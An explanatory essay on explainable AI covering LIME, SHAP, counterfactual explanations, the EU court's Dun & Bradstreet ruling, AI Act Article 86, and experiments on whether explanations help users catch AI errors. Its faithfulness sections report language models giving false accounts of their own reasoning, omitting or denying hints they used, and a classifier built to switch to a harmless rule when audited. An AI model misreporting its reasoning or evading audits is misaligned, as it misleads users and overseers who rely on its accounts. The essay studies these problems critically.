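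SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who share a $20 taxi. If Alice books, the ride costs $10, and Bob adds another $10 by joining. If Bob books, it costs $15 because his customer rating is worse, and Alice adds $5. Each should pay the average of what they add in the two cases, which is $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob.

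SHAP treats the facts about a patient as the friends and the score as the fare. It also needs a starting point, so suppose a typical patient takes one drug, fell once, and scores 1. Changing the drugs from one to two adds 1 point if we do it before changing the falls from one to five (from 1 × 1 to 2 × 1), and 5 points if we do it afterwards (from 1 × 5 to 2 × 5). SHAP credits the drugs with the average, 3 points. The same calculation gives the falls 6 points, and together they account for the 9-point difference between Ann and the typical patient. Real systems have too many inputs for SHAP to try every order, so it usually estimates the averages.

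A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, with one fewer drug, Ann would have scored 5 and the nurses wouldn't be watching her. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in 2017.

| Method | Ann (2 drugs, 5 falls) | Ben (5 drugs, 2 falls) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: weight of each drug and each fall | drugs 5, falls 2 | drugs 2, falls 5 |
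| SHAP: points above the typical patient | drugs 3, falls 6 | drugs 6, falls 3 |
| Counterfactual: score with one drug fewer | 5 | 8 |
| Counterfactual: score with one fall fewer | 8 | 5 |

For Ann, LIME makes the drugs look more important and SHAP makes the falls look more important. Both are right, because one more drug would raise her score more than one more fall would, but her falls account for most of the difference between her score and a typical patient's. If SHAP compared her with someone who had no drugs and no falls, it would give each factor 5 points. So a nurse who sees a pair of numbers beside a score can't interpret them without knowing what they measure.

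None of the numbers in the table is evidence that Ann is likely to fall, because all three methods run the scoring system on altered inputs and none uses any record of which patients actually fell. The table would be the same even if the real risk depended on adding drugs and falls instead of multiplying them.

The score is a bad one because a patient who takes nine sedating drugs and hasn't fallen yet scores 0. Anyone who saw the formula would notice this at once, but Ann's and Ben's explanations don't show it, because they describe the model only near two patients who have both fallen. This is a good argument for using simple models that people can read directly. Babic and colleagues favour such models for critical decisions, but point out that it may be impossible to find one that works as well as a more complex one on images or free text.

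### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A language model can also explain an answer in words, either by writing out its reasoning beforehand or by describing afterwards how it reached the answer. It can do this for any question, and the explanation is far easier to read than a table of weights, but it is much harder to tell whether the explanation is faithful to how the model produced the answer.

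An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, meaning convincing to its reader, and the reverse is also possible. A nurse might find "The score is high because 2 × 5 = 10" a baffling way to judge a patient's risk, even though it is faithful. "The score is high because Ann is frail" is plausible but unfaithful, because the system has no information about frailty.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explanations built after the fact can never be fully faithful. If a second model matched the original completely, people could read the second model, and the original would no longer be a black box. They conclude that any explanation of a black box must either be unfaithful or have unknown faithfulness. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Ann's weights leave out the multiplication, but they are accurate about what one more drug would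 do. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from completeness, and a short explanation can be incomplete without being false. Users or auditors can also test part of an explanation by changing an input and checking whether the score moves as the explanation predicts.

Their suspicion is more justified when the supplier has something to hide. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that sorted real people by race but switched to a harmless rule when it received the slightly unnatural records that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. A lender could do the same, and a rejected applicant couldn't discover it from the explanation alone.

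A language model can give a false account of how it produced an output without anyone intending to deceive. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the approximate total, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, separately from learning to add.

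That explanation is unfaithful, but it is still an excellent reason to believe the answer, because anyone can follow the schoolbook steps and confirm that 36 + 59 is 95. A user who only wants to know whether the sum is right doesn't need an accurate account of how the model computed it. The explanation is not, however, evidence that the model can be trusted with the next sum.

### Testing whether stated reasoning reveals what drove an answer

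Researchers usually can't trace a long piece of reasoning step by step, so they add something to the prompt that is likely to influence the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their reasoning before answering. They then asked the questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than its faithful reasoning, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

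That year, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the same question with the places swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The arguments can't have determined the answers, because something had pushed the model towards the same word whichever way round the question was. This happened with 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

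Much the same model had a rate of 0.04% in one experiment and 75% in the other, so neither figure should be quoted as the rate at which AI reasoning is unfaithful. Chen's team looked only at cases where they had planted a hidden influence, and their hints were easy to use without any writing. In August 2025, the evaluation group METR repeated the idea with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them to get any benefit, and the models' reasoning then nearly always revealed the hint. It makes sense that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. It is therefore much less informative for a dose that a model can recall in one step than for a long calculation.

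Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. William Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) found that models could deny using a hint even when the experiment showed that they had used it and the instructions allowed it. The kidney-dosing study, also from 2026, in which chatbots changed a dose when investigators asked them to explain it, supports the same conclusion. Newer models have since replaced all those used in these experiments, so the percentages are probably out of date. The reason for doubt still applies, because a model can still produce a fluent account of its answer without an accurate record of what caused it.

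Hidden influences matter even when the stated reasons are good. Suppose the pharmacist types, "My colleague thinks it's 1,000 mg. Is that right?" The chatbot agrees and gives a plausible explanation of how the kidneys clear metformin. She now thinks two sources support the figure, but she still has only one if the chatbot agreed just because she mentioned her colleague. She could find out by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning any figure, which would tell her more than asking the chatbot whether her colleague's opinion influenced it.

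### The argument for justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues think that this search for what really produced the system's output is mostly misdirected. They start from their distinction between motivating and normative reasons, which they illustrate with an example. John fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease, so he donates blood, knowing that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish for a test is his motivating reason and fully explains why he donates, but it isn't a good normative reason, because he knows that his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk.

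Their argument about AI is roughly this:

1. An explanation of an output has to give the reasons that actually moved the system.
2. Methods such as LIME and SHAP don't give those reasons, because they build a simpler model afterwards and describe that instead.
3. A justification needs only good reasons for the output, which people can give without knowing what moved the system.
4. People can reasonably trust something they don't understand, as they do with paracetamol.
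5. So people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

They add that understanding a program isn't enough to trust it either. A simple program for allocating donated organs might be fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Although everyone could understand this program, nobody who did would trust it.

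The second step is weaker than it looks. Babic and colleagues call LIME's output a rationalisation because a loan applicant called Steve would get different weights from another applicant called Stacey, and no single straight line can follow a curve everywhere. But Ann's and Ben's weights differ too, and each set is accurate for its own patient. If Steve wants to know what would have got him the loan, he needs weights that hold near his own case, even if they are wrong for Stacey. Their stronger point is that the weights don't reveal the mechanism, since nobody could tell from "drugs 5, falls 2" that the system multiplies.

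The third step is convincing, but Babic and colleagues chiefly mean an ethical justification, which they define as an acceptable ethical defence of how the benefits and harms of using the AI are likely to be distributed. In one of their examples, a program ranks 100 patients waiting for a transplant. The 50 Black patients are all in their twenties and healthy, the 50 White patients are all in their fifties and in poor health, and the program ranks every White patient above every Black one. A Black patient called Tom comes 57th. He can object without seeing the code, and it is hard to think of reasons that would satisfy him, though Babic and colleagues allow that a random draw might in some circumstances. The correct ranking is presumably the one with the best reasons behind it, so a justification for an output like this is also a reason to think the output is correct.

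A prediction is different. Babic and colleagues also discuss a Stanford model that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within three to twelve months. They ask whether giving patients this information respects their dignity and autonomy. A hospital might have an excellent answer, based on the value of good palliative care and on first asking patients what they want to know. A patient could accept that answer and still have no reason to believe that she has less than a year to live, because that depends on her illness.

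Babic and colleagues give a good defence of using unexplained models, but the only reason it gives her, or a pharmacist who wants the right dose, to believe one prediction is that the model is generally reliable. Someone could extend their idea by asking for normative reasons for belief, which are considerations that favour the prediction's being true, such as a scan or a row in the regulator's table. Those would be case-specific grounds, which an ethical defence of the program doesn't contain.

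### What an explanation can catch

The red sports car example actually supports giving explanations. People stop trusting the organ program when they learn how it works, and they are right to. Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that people can lose trust in an algorithm on learning that its process is unreliable. But a patient deciding whether to accept a ranking needs to know when to distrust it as much as when to trust it. A test score might not reveal the problem, because few patients own red sports cars, so the penalty would hardly change the average.

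The appeals court in their comparison ignores the trial judge's motives, but they similarly concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. They treat this as an extreme exception, but AI systems fairly often base outputs on something irrelevant, which is the equivalent of a bribe. The pneumonia classifier relied on a metal marker, and the husky classifier relied on snow. LIME's inventors had trained the husky classifier badly on purpose, and most of the students who initially trusted it stopped once they saw the snow highlighted.

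Explanations can also expose wrong inputs, which is probably the most useful thing they do for ordinary users. Suppose a clerk entered one of Ann's falls twice. Even without knowing how the score works, Ann can see "5 falls" in the explanation and say that there were 4. The nurse can then see from the counterfactual that the mistake matters, since with four falls Ann scores 8 and comes off the list. The woman whom NarxCare flagged because of her pets' prescriptions could have corrected her score in the same way if she had seen the prescriptions it was based on.

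Users can find a fault in how an output was produced without being able to work out the right output themselves. Babic and colleagues defend using AI to combine admissions criteria by observing that a law school might know that only grades and admission-test scores should count, yet not know how best to combine them. In that case, a rejected applicant who finds "postcode" among the factors has found a fault, even though she couldn't have calculated her own score.

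An explanation with no visible fault may justify only slightly more confidence in an output. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are right, and explanations reveal something suspicious in half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Users would then see a suspicious explanation for 25 wrong outputs and about 48 right ones. About a third of these outputs would be wrong, compared with 5% of all outputs, so they would be well worth investigating. Of the outputs whose explanations look fine, about 97.3% would be right, compared with 95% of all outputs.

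An explanation can give strong grounds for doubting an output but usually gives only weak grounds for believing one. It supports the output only if it would look worse when the output was wrong. If a chatbot writes an equally sensible paragraph for right and wrong doses, reading it leaves the figure at 95%. Users must also notice the fault, and experiments suggest they often don't. Some faults aren't visible in the explanation at all. For example, the hospital's formula combines the number of drugs and the number of falls badly, even though both are relevant and may be correct.

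### CK and the ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns an explanation that didn't fit the decision it was supposed to explain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

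CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm had given her a score and told her that certain social and demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". It fought the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that what the firm had told her wasn't enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The firm told her nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation, so CK went to court again.

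More seriously, the Vienna court then noticed that CK's credit standing was very good according to the information she had received, including the score, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Either the firm had used a different calculation for the phone company or it had described the calculation wrongly, and she had no way to find out which.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the firm should disclose at least:

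- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a firm treats everyone in a certain age band alike.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that all this was true, and said the firm should therefore supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and six months after hers. The first four items would let her, or someone helping her, recalculate her own score. But a firm could invent a formula that produced the right number for one person, and it would be far harder to invent one that fitted a year of scores.

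In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation. The firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, however complicated the system is. The Court also held that a firm doesn't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

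The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible story about CK's credit would not be enough. But the Vienna court had also asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can find out whether it is accurate, and the Court didn't answer yes or no. It said that people can check their personal data under a separate right to see it. If the firm had withheld the profile it sent to the phone company, CK could demand that too. If the real profile differed from the result she had been given, the firm had to explain the difference. All of these remedies require further disclosures from the firm, and the Court didn't endorse the expert's list of scores, the one item meant for testing whether the disclosures were true.

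The Court held that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court could at least have an expert examine the formula, although the Court described their task as balancing competing rights, not checking the firm's explanation.

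CK could easily understand an explanation that meets the Court's standard, such as "with two more years at your current address, you would have passed", but she couldn't test it without waiting two years. She could test the formula and the scores from the expert's list, but probably only with a statistician's help. It would be best to give her that explanation and give the rest to an expert working for the court, and the ruling leaves room for that.

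Even full disclosure would show only how the firm had calculated CK's score, not that she was likely to miss a payment. If she knew that she had always paid her bills, she already had better grounds for judging that risk than anything in the formula. The explanation would mainly help her find out whether the firm had used the wrong address or someone else's debts, and dispute the score if it had.

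### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, but it has almost no practical effect yet. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, but Article 86 excludes one of its categories, critical infrastructure.

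Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Just before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Lawmakers said this was partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards had appeared by then. The new list of dates doesn't mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so formally the article has applied since August.

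The right has very little to apply to, however, because it exists only if a system is high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Anyone can already read the list in Annex III, but it doesn't settle which systems are high-risk, because some systems on it escape that label under conditions that are also in the postponed sections.

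The amended Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every Annex III system in use in December 2026 falls into this group. A special rule for systems intended for public authorities gives their suppliers and users until August 2030 to comply. A private employer could apparently keep using an unchanged recruitment tool after December 2027 without owing rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86. This is an inference from reading the provisions together, since none of them states the consequence for Article 86, and a court might read them more generously.

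The delay makes no difference to someone like CK, because the GDPR already gives her a right to an explanation, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide one. It matters more to people whose cases were decided by a person with a computer's help. The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 is broader, since its recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on an AI system's output. A job applicant whom a recruiter turned down after looking at a low score and giving some thought to the rest of the file may therefore have no right to an explanation until Article 86 applies.

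## Whether explanations help users tell right from wrong

CK could have received a full and honest explanation of her credit score and still not known whether the score was right. Experiments on people who use AI advice suggest this is common. Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an output, but much less often help them reject a wrong one. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs overreliance.

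*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's output. In the paper's main example, an AI system answers that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. With only that answer, a person has to trust the system or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws the path, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

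The check can confirm that a maze has a way out but not that it has none, since a line that runs through a wall rules out only that route. Its usefulness also depends on the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the person learns almost nothing about the other two from a line to one of them. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

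Most explanations are less useful than the path. Suppose a system classifies film reviews as positive or negative and highlights the words that most influenced its decision. One review praises the special effects at length and then concludes that the film was terrible. The system calls it positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may faithfully explain the decision, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with a wrong answer. Highlighting works well if a user asks where Einstein was born and the system highlights a sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm.

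Even an unreliable AI system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person can name the object in a photograph 80% of the time and an AI system only 10% of the time, but the system's explanations always show whether its answer is right. The person can accept the 10% of answers that are right and work out the rest alone. This raises the person's accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, even though the system's general reliability would give nobody a reason to consult it.

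### What the earlier experiments found

Researchers often ask whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone beat both the person and the team. People in those studies would therefore have done better by accepting every output without checking it.

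Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons from published experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI that explained its output. Most of the explanations showed the factors behind a prediction, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. In 21 comparisons, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In three, they did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. They also did better in the other five, which included mazes and trivia questions, and only in those five did Fok and Weld judge that the explanations let people check the AI's answer.

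The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld made those judgements about experiments whose results they could already see. Of two experiments with multiple-choice questions on long texts, they classed one as allowing checking and the other as not, apparently because the first used interactive explanations. Most of the 29 experiments tested lists of factors or highlighted words, so they are weak evidence about chatbots that write fluent paragraphs.

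### A score for explanations

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned verifiability into something researchers can measure for chatbots. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, first sees a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is correct. A rater then judges the same answer with the chatbot's explanation. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was. For each group, the researchers work out the share of answers that raters judge correctly once they have the explanation. The score, which they call error verifiability, is the average of the four shares:

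v = ¼ × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a rater accepts everything it says. The rater's verdicts are 90% correct, but the rater never catches an error. The formula gives this rater 1 for both groups of right answers and 0 for both groups of wrong ones, so the score is 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin.

The table compares this rater with the results for two real models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved 78% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger one, solved 96%.

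| Group of answers | Accepts everything | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁: wrong, and the first verdict missed it | 0 | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| v₂: wrong, and the first verdict caught it | 0 | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| v₃: right, but the first verdict rejected it | 1 | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| v₄: right, and the first verdict accepted it | 1 | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Error verifiability | 0.5 | 0.804 | 0.569 |

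With DeepSeek's explanations, the raters did only slightly better than someone who accepts every answer. The second row is the most worrying because raters given an explanation accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers that raters had caught without one.

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions and found that the more accurate models tended to score lower. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 90% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500 and had the highest score of any model on that set, 0.833.

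### How far to trust the raters

Nearly all these verdicts came from three small AI models, because collecting enough human ones would have been too expensive. To see whether the models judged as people do, Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 students on 40 of the MATH500 problems. Agreement was moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people could still react differently from the models in many cases.

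The comparison between the first and second verdicts is also not quite fair. The raters, which were models, could reason briefly before judging a bare answer but had to reply at once when they read an explanation. Zhu and colleagues chose these settings because they matched the students best. Still, some of DeepSeek's convincing errors may have got through because the raters had no chance to think rather than because the explanation misled them.

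Question difficulty also complicates the comparison between strong and weak models. A strong model mostly fails on hard questions, and a question DeepSeek gets wrong will probably be too hard for a small rater as well, whatever the explanation. Strong models also make few mistakes to study. DeepSeek, for example, got only 1.5% of the MATH500 problems wrong. The finding is therefore believable for raters who know less than the model they are judging, as many users do, but it doesn't prove that better models write more misleading explanations.

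The evidence from training is better, because it follows the same model from one stage to the next. Developers usually train a model first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. After preference training, the overall score of the two models that Zhu and colleagues followed fell on GSM8K but rose on the other three sets of questions. For both models and on all four sets, raters accepted more right and wrong answers alike, so on average they became better at judging right answers and worse at judging wrong ones. On GSM8K, for example, the share of previously missed errors that raters caught in one model, Tulu 3.1, fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. The errors that remain after training may also be harder ones.

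The students themselves judged answers no more accurately with explanations (80.9% correct) than without them (83.6%). Each student saw eight answers with explanations and eight without, so the difference is about four verdicts out of 152 and could easily be chance. The students had to pass a mathematics test to take part, so they could presumably often work out for themselves whether an answer was right.

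Explanations seemed to help the model raters a great deal on the same problems, raising their scores from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to reply immediately. Part of that increase comes from how the problems were selected, since half were ones that a model had already misjudged. When the models could reason briefly about the answer without an explanation, they scored 85.0%, so an explanation helped them about as much as brief reasoning did.

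### Changing the explanation

Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more formal wording and shorter text all lowered the scores on GSM8K and had mixed effects elsewhere. Model raters may be poor substitutes for people here, since Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a more readable layout helped people find errors. A person may skip a dense paragraph that a model would process in full.

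Making the least confident answers sound uncertain didn't help much either. The gain was usually below 0.02, and making every answer sound uncertain worked just as well. Steyvers's team had found that wording matched to a model's internal confidence did help people. The results most likely differ because the small models' confidence in the newer study was a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

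Two other methods worked. The one for mathematics compares an answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrites the explanation to point out where they differ. It raised the score for all three models tested, by 0.024 to 0.083. It had no consistent effect on factual questions, probably because a model can repeat the same error in every attempt.

For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the explanation. A small model then rewrote the explanation, adding a visible note to any claim that Claude had judged false or couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. But a user who reads these notes is relying on the stronger model's general reliability, and might do better to ask that model the question directly.

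Both methods add information that the original explanation lacked. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, because a clearer account of the same reasoning gives the reader nothing new to check the answer against.

### Accepting more of everything

A larger experiment with people found the same shift towards acceptance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and advice from an AI system, which was correct for 75% of them. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

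Some participants saw only the system's overall advice. Others also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. Half of each group also got written explanations. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate when a participant followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, which, with only two options, is the same as answering correctly.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
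|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, with an explanation | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, with explanations | 66.9% |

Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points for those who saw the separate advice too. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could be chance. The gain came from following a system that was usually right (accepting all of its advice would have scored 75%), and there was no sign that people had become better at spotting its errors.

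Showing the separate advice had a similar effect, mainly when the assessments based on the photographs and the technical details agreed. People then followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, but overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation. But agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right in this experiment, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the system was right equally often whether or not its two assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they were hardly independent.

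The participants' mistake was understandable. In many real systems, agreement probably does make an output more likely to be right, and nobody told them that here it didn't. They also ignored disagreement, which is harder to excuse. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that a visible conflict would make people look more carefully at the car, but it barely changed the participants' decisions.

### Explanations compared with sources

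Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. They suggest that explanations and sources might have different effects because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. They also criticize most studies for recording whether people relied on an answer but not whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

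Their best evidence for the contrast between explanations and sources is an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The experiment gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of them wrong. Depending on the question, its answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting details, with three links, or with both.

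| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. This is because the researchers kept only questions that most people in a trial had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers were usually the ones that people would have guessed.

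Explanations made users more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference could be due to chance. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But users given sources still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers.

The links helped even though participants clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. The improvement more likely came from the few who clicked than from the mere presence of respectable links. Some participants did write that links made Theta more credible, but credibility alone should have increased agreement with wrong answers too. If only those who clicked changed their minds, the 10-point fall in agreement with wrong answers would require a little over a third of them to reject a wrong answer that they would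 otherwise have accepted. In the comments, 45 people mentioned going against Theta when the links contradicted it.

The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on. Checking them also took time. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, people spent an average of 1.39 minutes on it with sources and 0.89 minutes without them.

Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit for wrong answers, and agreement with those answers rose again from 68.2% to 76.9%. Explanations seem to make people less inclined to investigate. When a wrong answer came alone, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

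Some explanations did reveal errors, however. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Kim and colleagues didn't plant these contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made the errors easier to spot. But the result fits Fok and Weld's thesis, because a reader can do the division without knowing anything about Brazil.

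### Evidence on the same screen

People check evidence much more when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could click to open two short documents beside each verdict, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim.

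Participants used 73.4% of the system's right verdicts and only 35.7% of its wrong ones. These rates did not differ reliably between people who had an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the system's uncertainty, or neither. People with an explanation did read less, and only 55% to 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. The explanations summarised the documents, so people may have had less need to open them, and those who had explanations didn't use noticeably more wrong verdicts.

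These participants were far better than Kim's at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole improvement to the documents. Everyone in the fact-checking study had the documents, so we don't know how well people would have done without them. The system also displayed a certainty score, and the claims may have been easier. Participants who were unsure could choose more research, whereas Kim's had to commit to an answer.

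Users who are given evidence still have to judge it. Warren and colleagues hid the documents' sources from participants and told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some tried to guess the sources from the format and language, and tended to believe documents that contained statistics. A fluent system could exploit that habit as easily as it can exploit a preference for long explanations.

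### When explanations do help

The experiments conflict less once we consider whether the explanation lets users check the answer. Someone shown a path through a maze can check it against the maze, and someone given two population figures can divide one by the other. A car buyer who reads that a price is fair because the mileage is low learns the system's reason, but needs to know the market to tell whether the price is right. Microsoft's advice to designers, *Verification-focused explanations*, adopts this distinction. For mazes and factual questions, it recommends explanations that users can check, but it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

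Explanations can also help people judge when to hand a task to the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by von Zahn and colleagues in which people became better at this when explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from their own. Fok and Weld's thesis doesn't obviously cover this benefit, since a person can learn where a system is stronger without verifying any single output.

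Information about where a system tends to fail may help in the same way. Blanchard and colleagues report that a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnoses. Descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI system gets wrong did help people catch more errors in three different tasks. Such descriptions still concern general reliability, but over a narrower reference class. Users can use them to decide which outputs are worth checking.

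The remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, following the system is sensible even when it fails. They prefer to judge the user's strategy by whether the user follows the AI when it can be expected to do better. By that standard, explanations helped the car buyers, who were too reluctant to follow a system that was more accurate than they were. But telling them the system's success rate might have done the same, and would have been more candid about why they should follow it.

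A user who wants to know whether a particular output is right needs more than encouragement to accept it, because that encouragement can do harm where the system is often wrong. On average, showing the car buyers the separate advice made them follow right advice about 5 percentage points more often and override wrong advice about 6 points less often. If those shifts stayed the same, the display would reduce correct decisions for any system that was right less than about 55% of the time, which is how often the pharmacist's system was right on rarely used drugs for dialysis patients.

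## Answers that come with sources

Researchers had supplied the links that helped people reject the fictional chatbot Theta's wrong answers. In an ordinary system, a citation's value depends on how the system came to attach it and on whether the cited page supports the answer.

### How a system attaches sources

Most search assistants turn the user's question into search queries, collect pages, and give them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer with links to some of the pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeatedly put 651 questions to a small OpenAI model with web search. The model cited 22,315 web addresses, all of which its searches had returned. A user of such a system can expect a link to lead to a real page and can compare that page with the answer. But the model may have misread the page, or ignored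 it and answered from memory.

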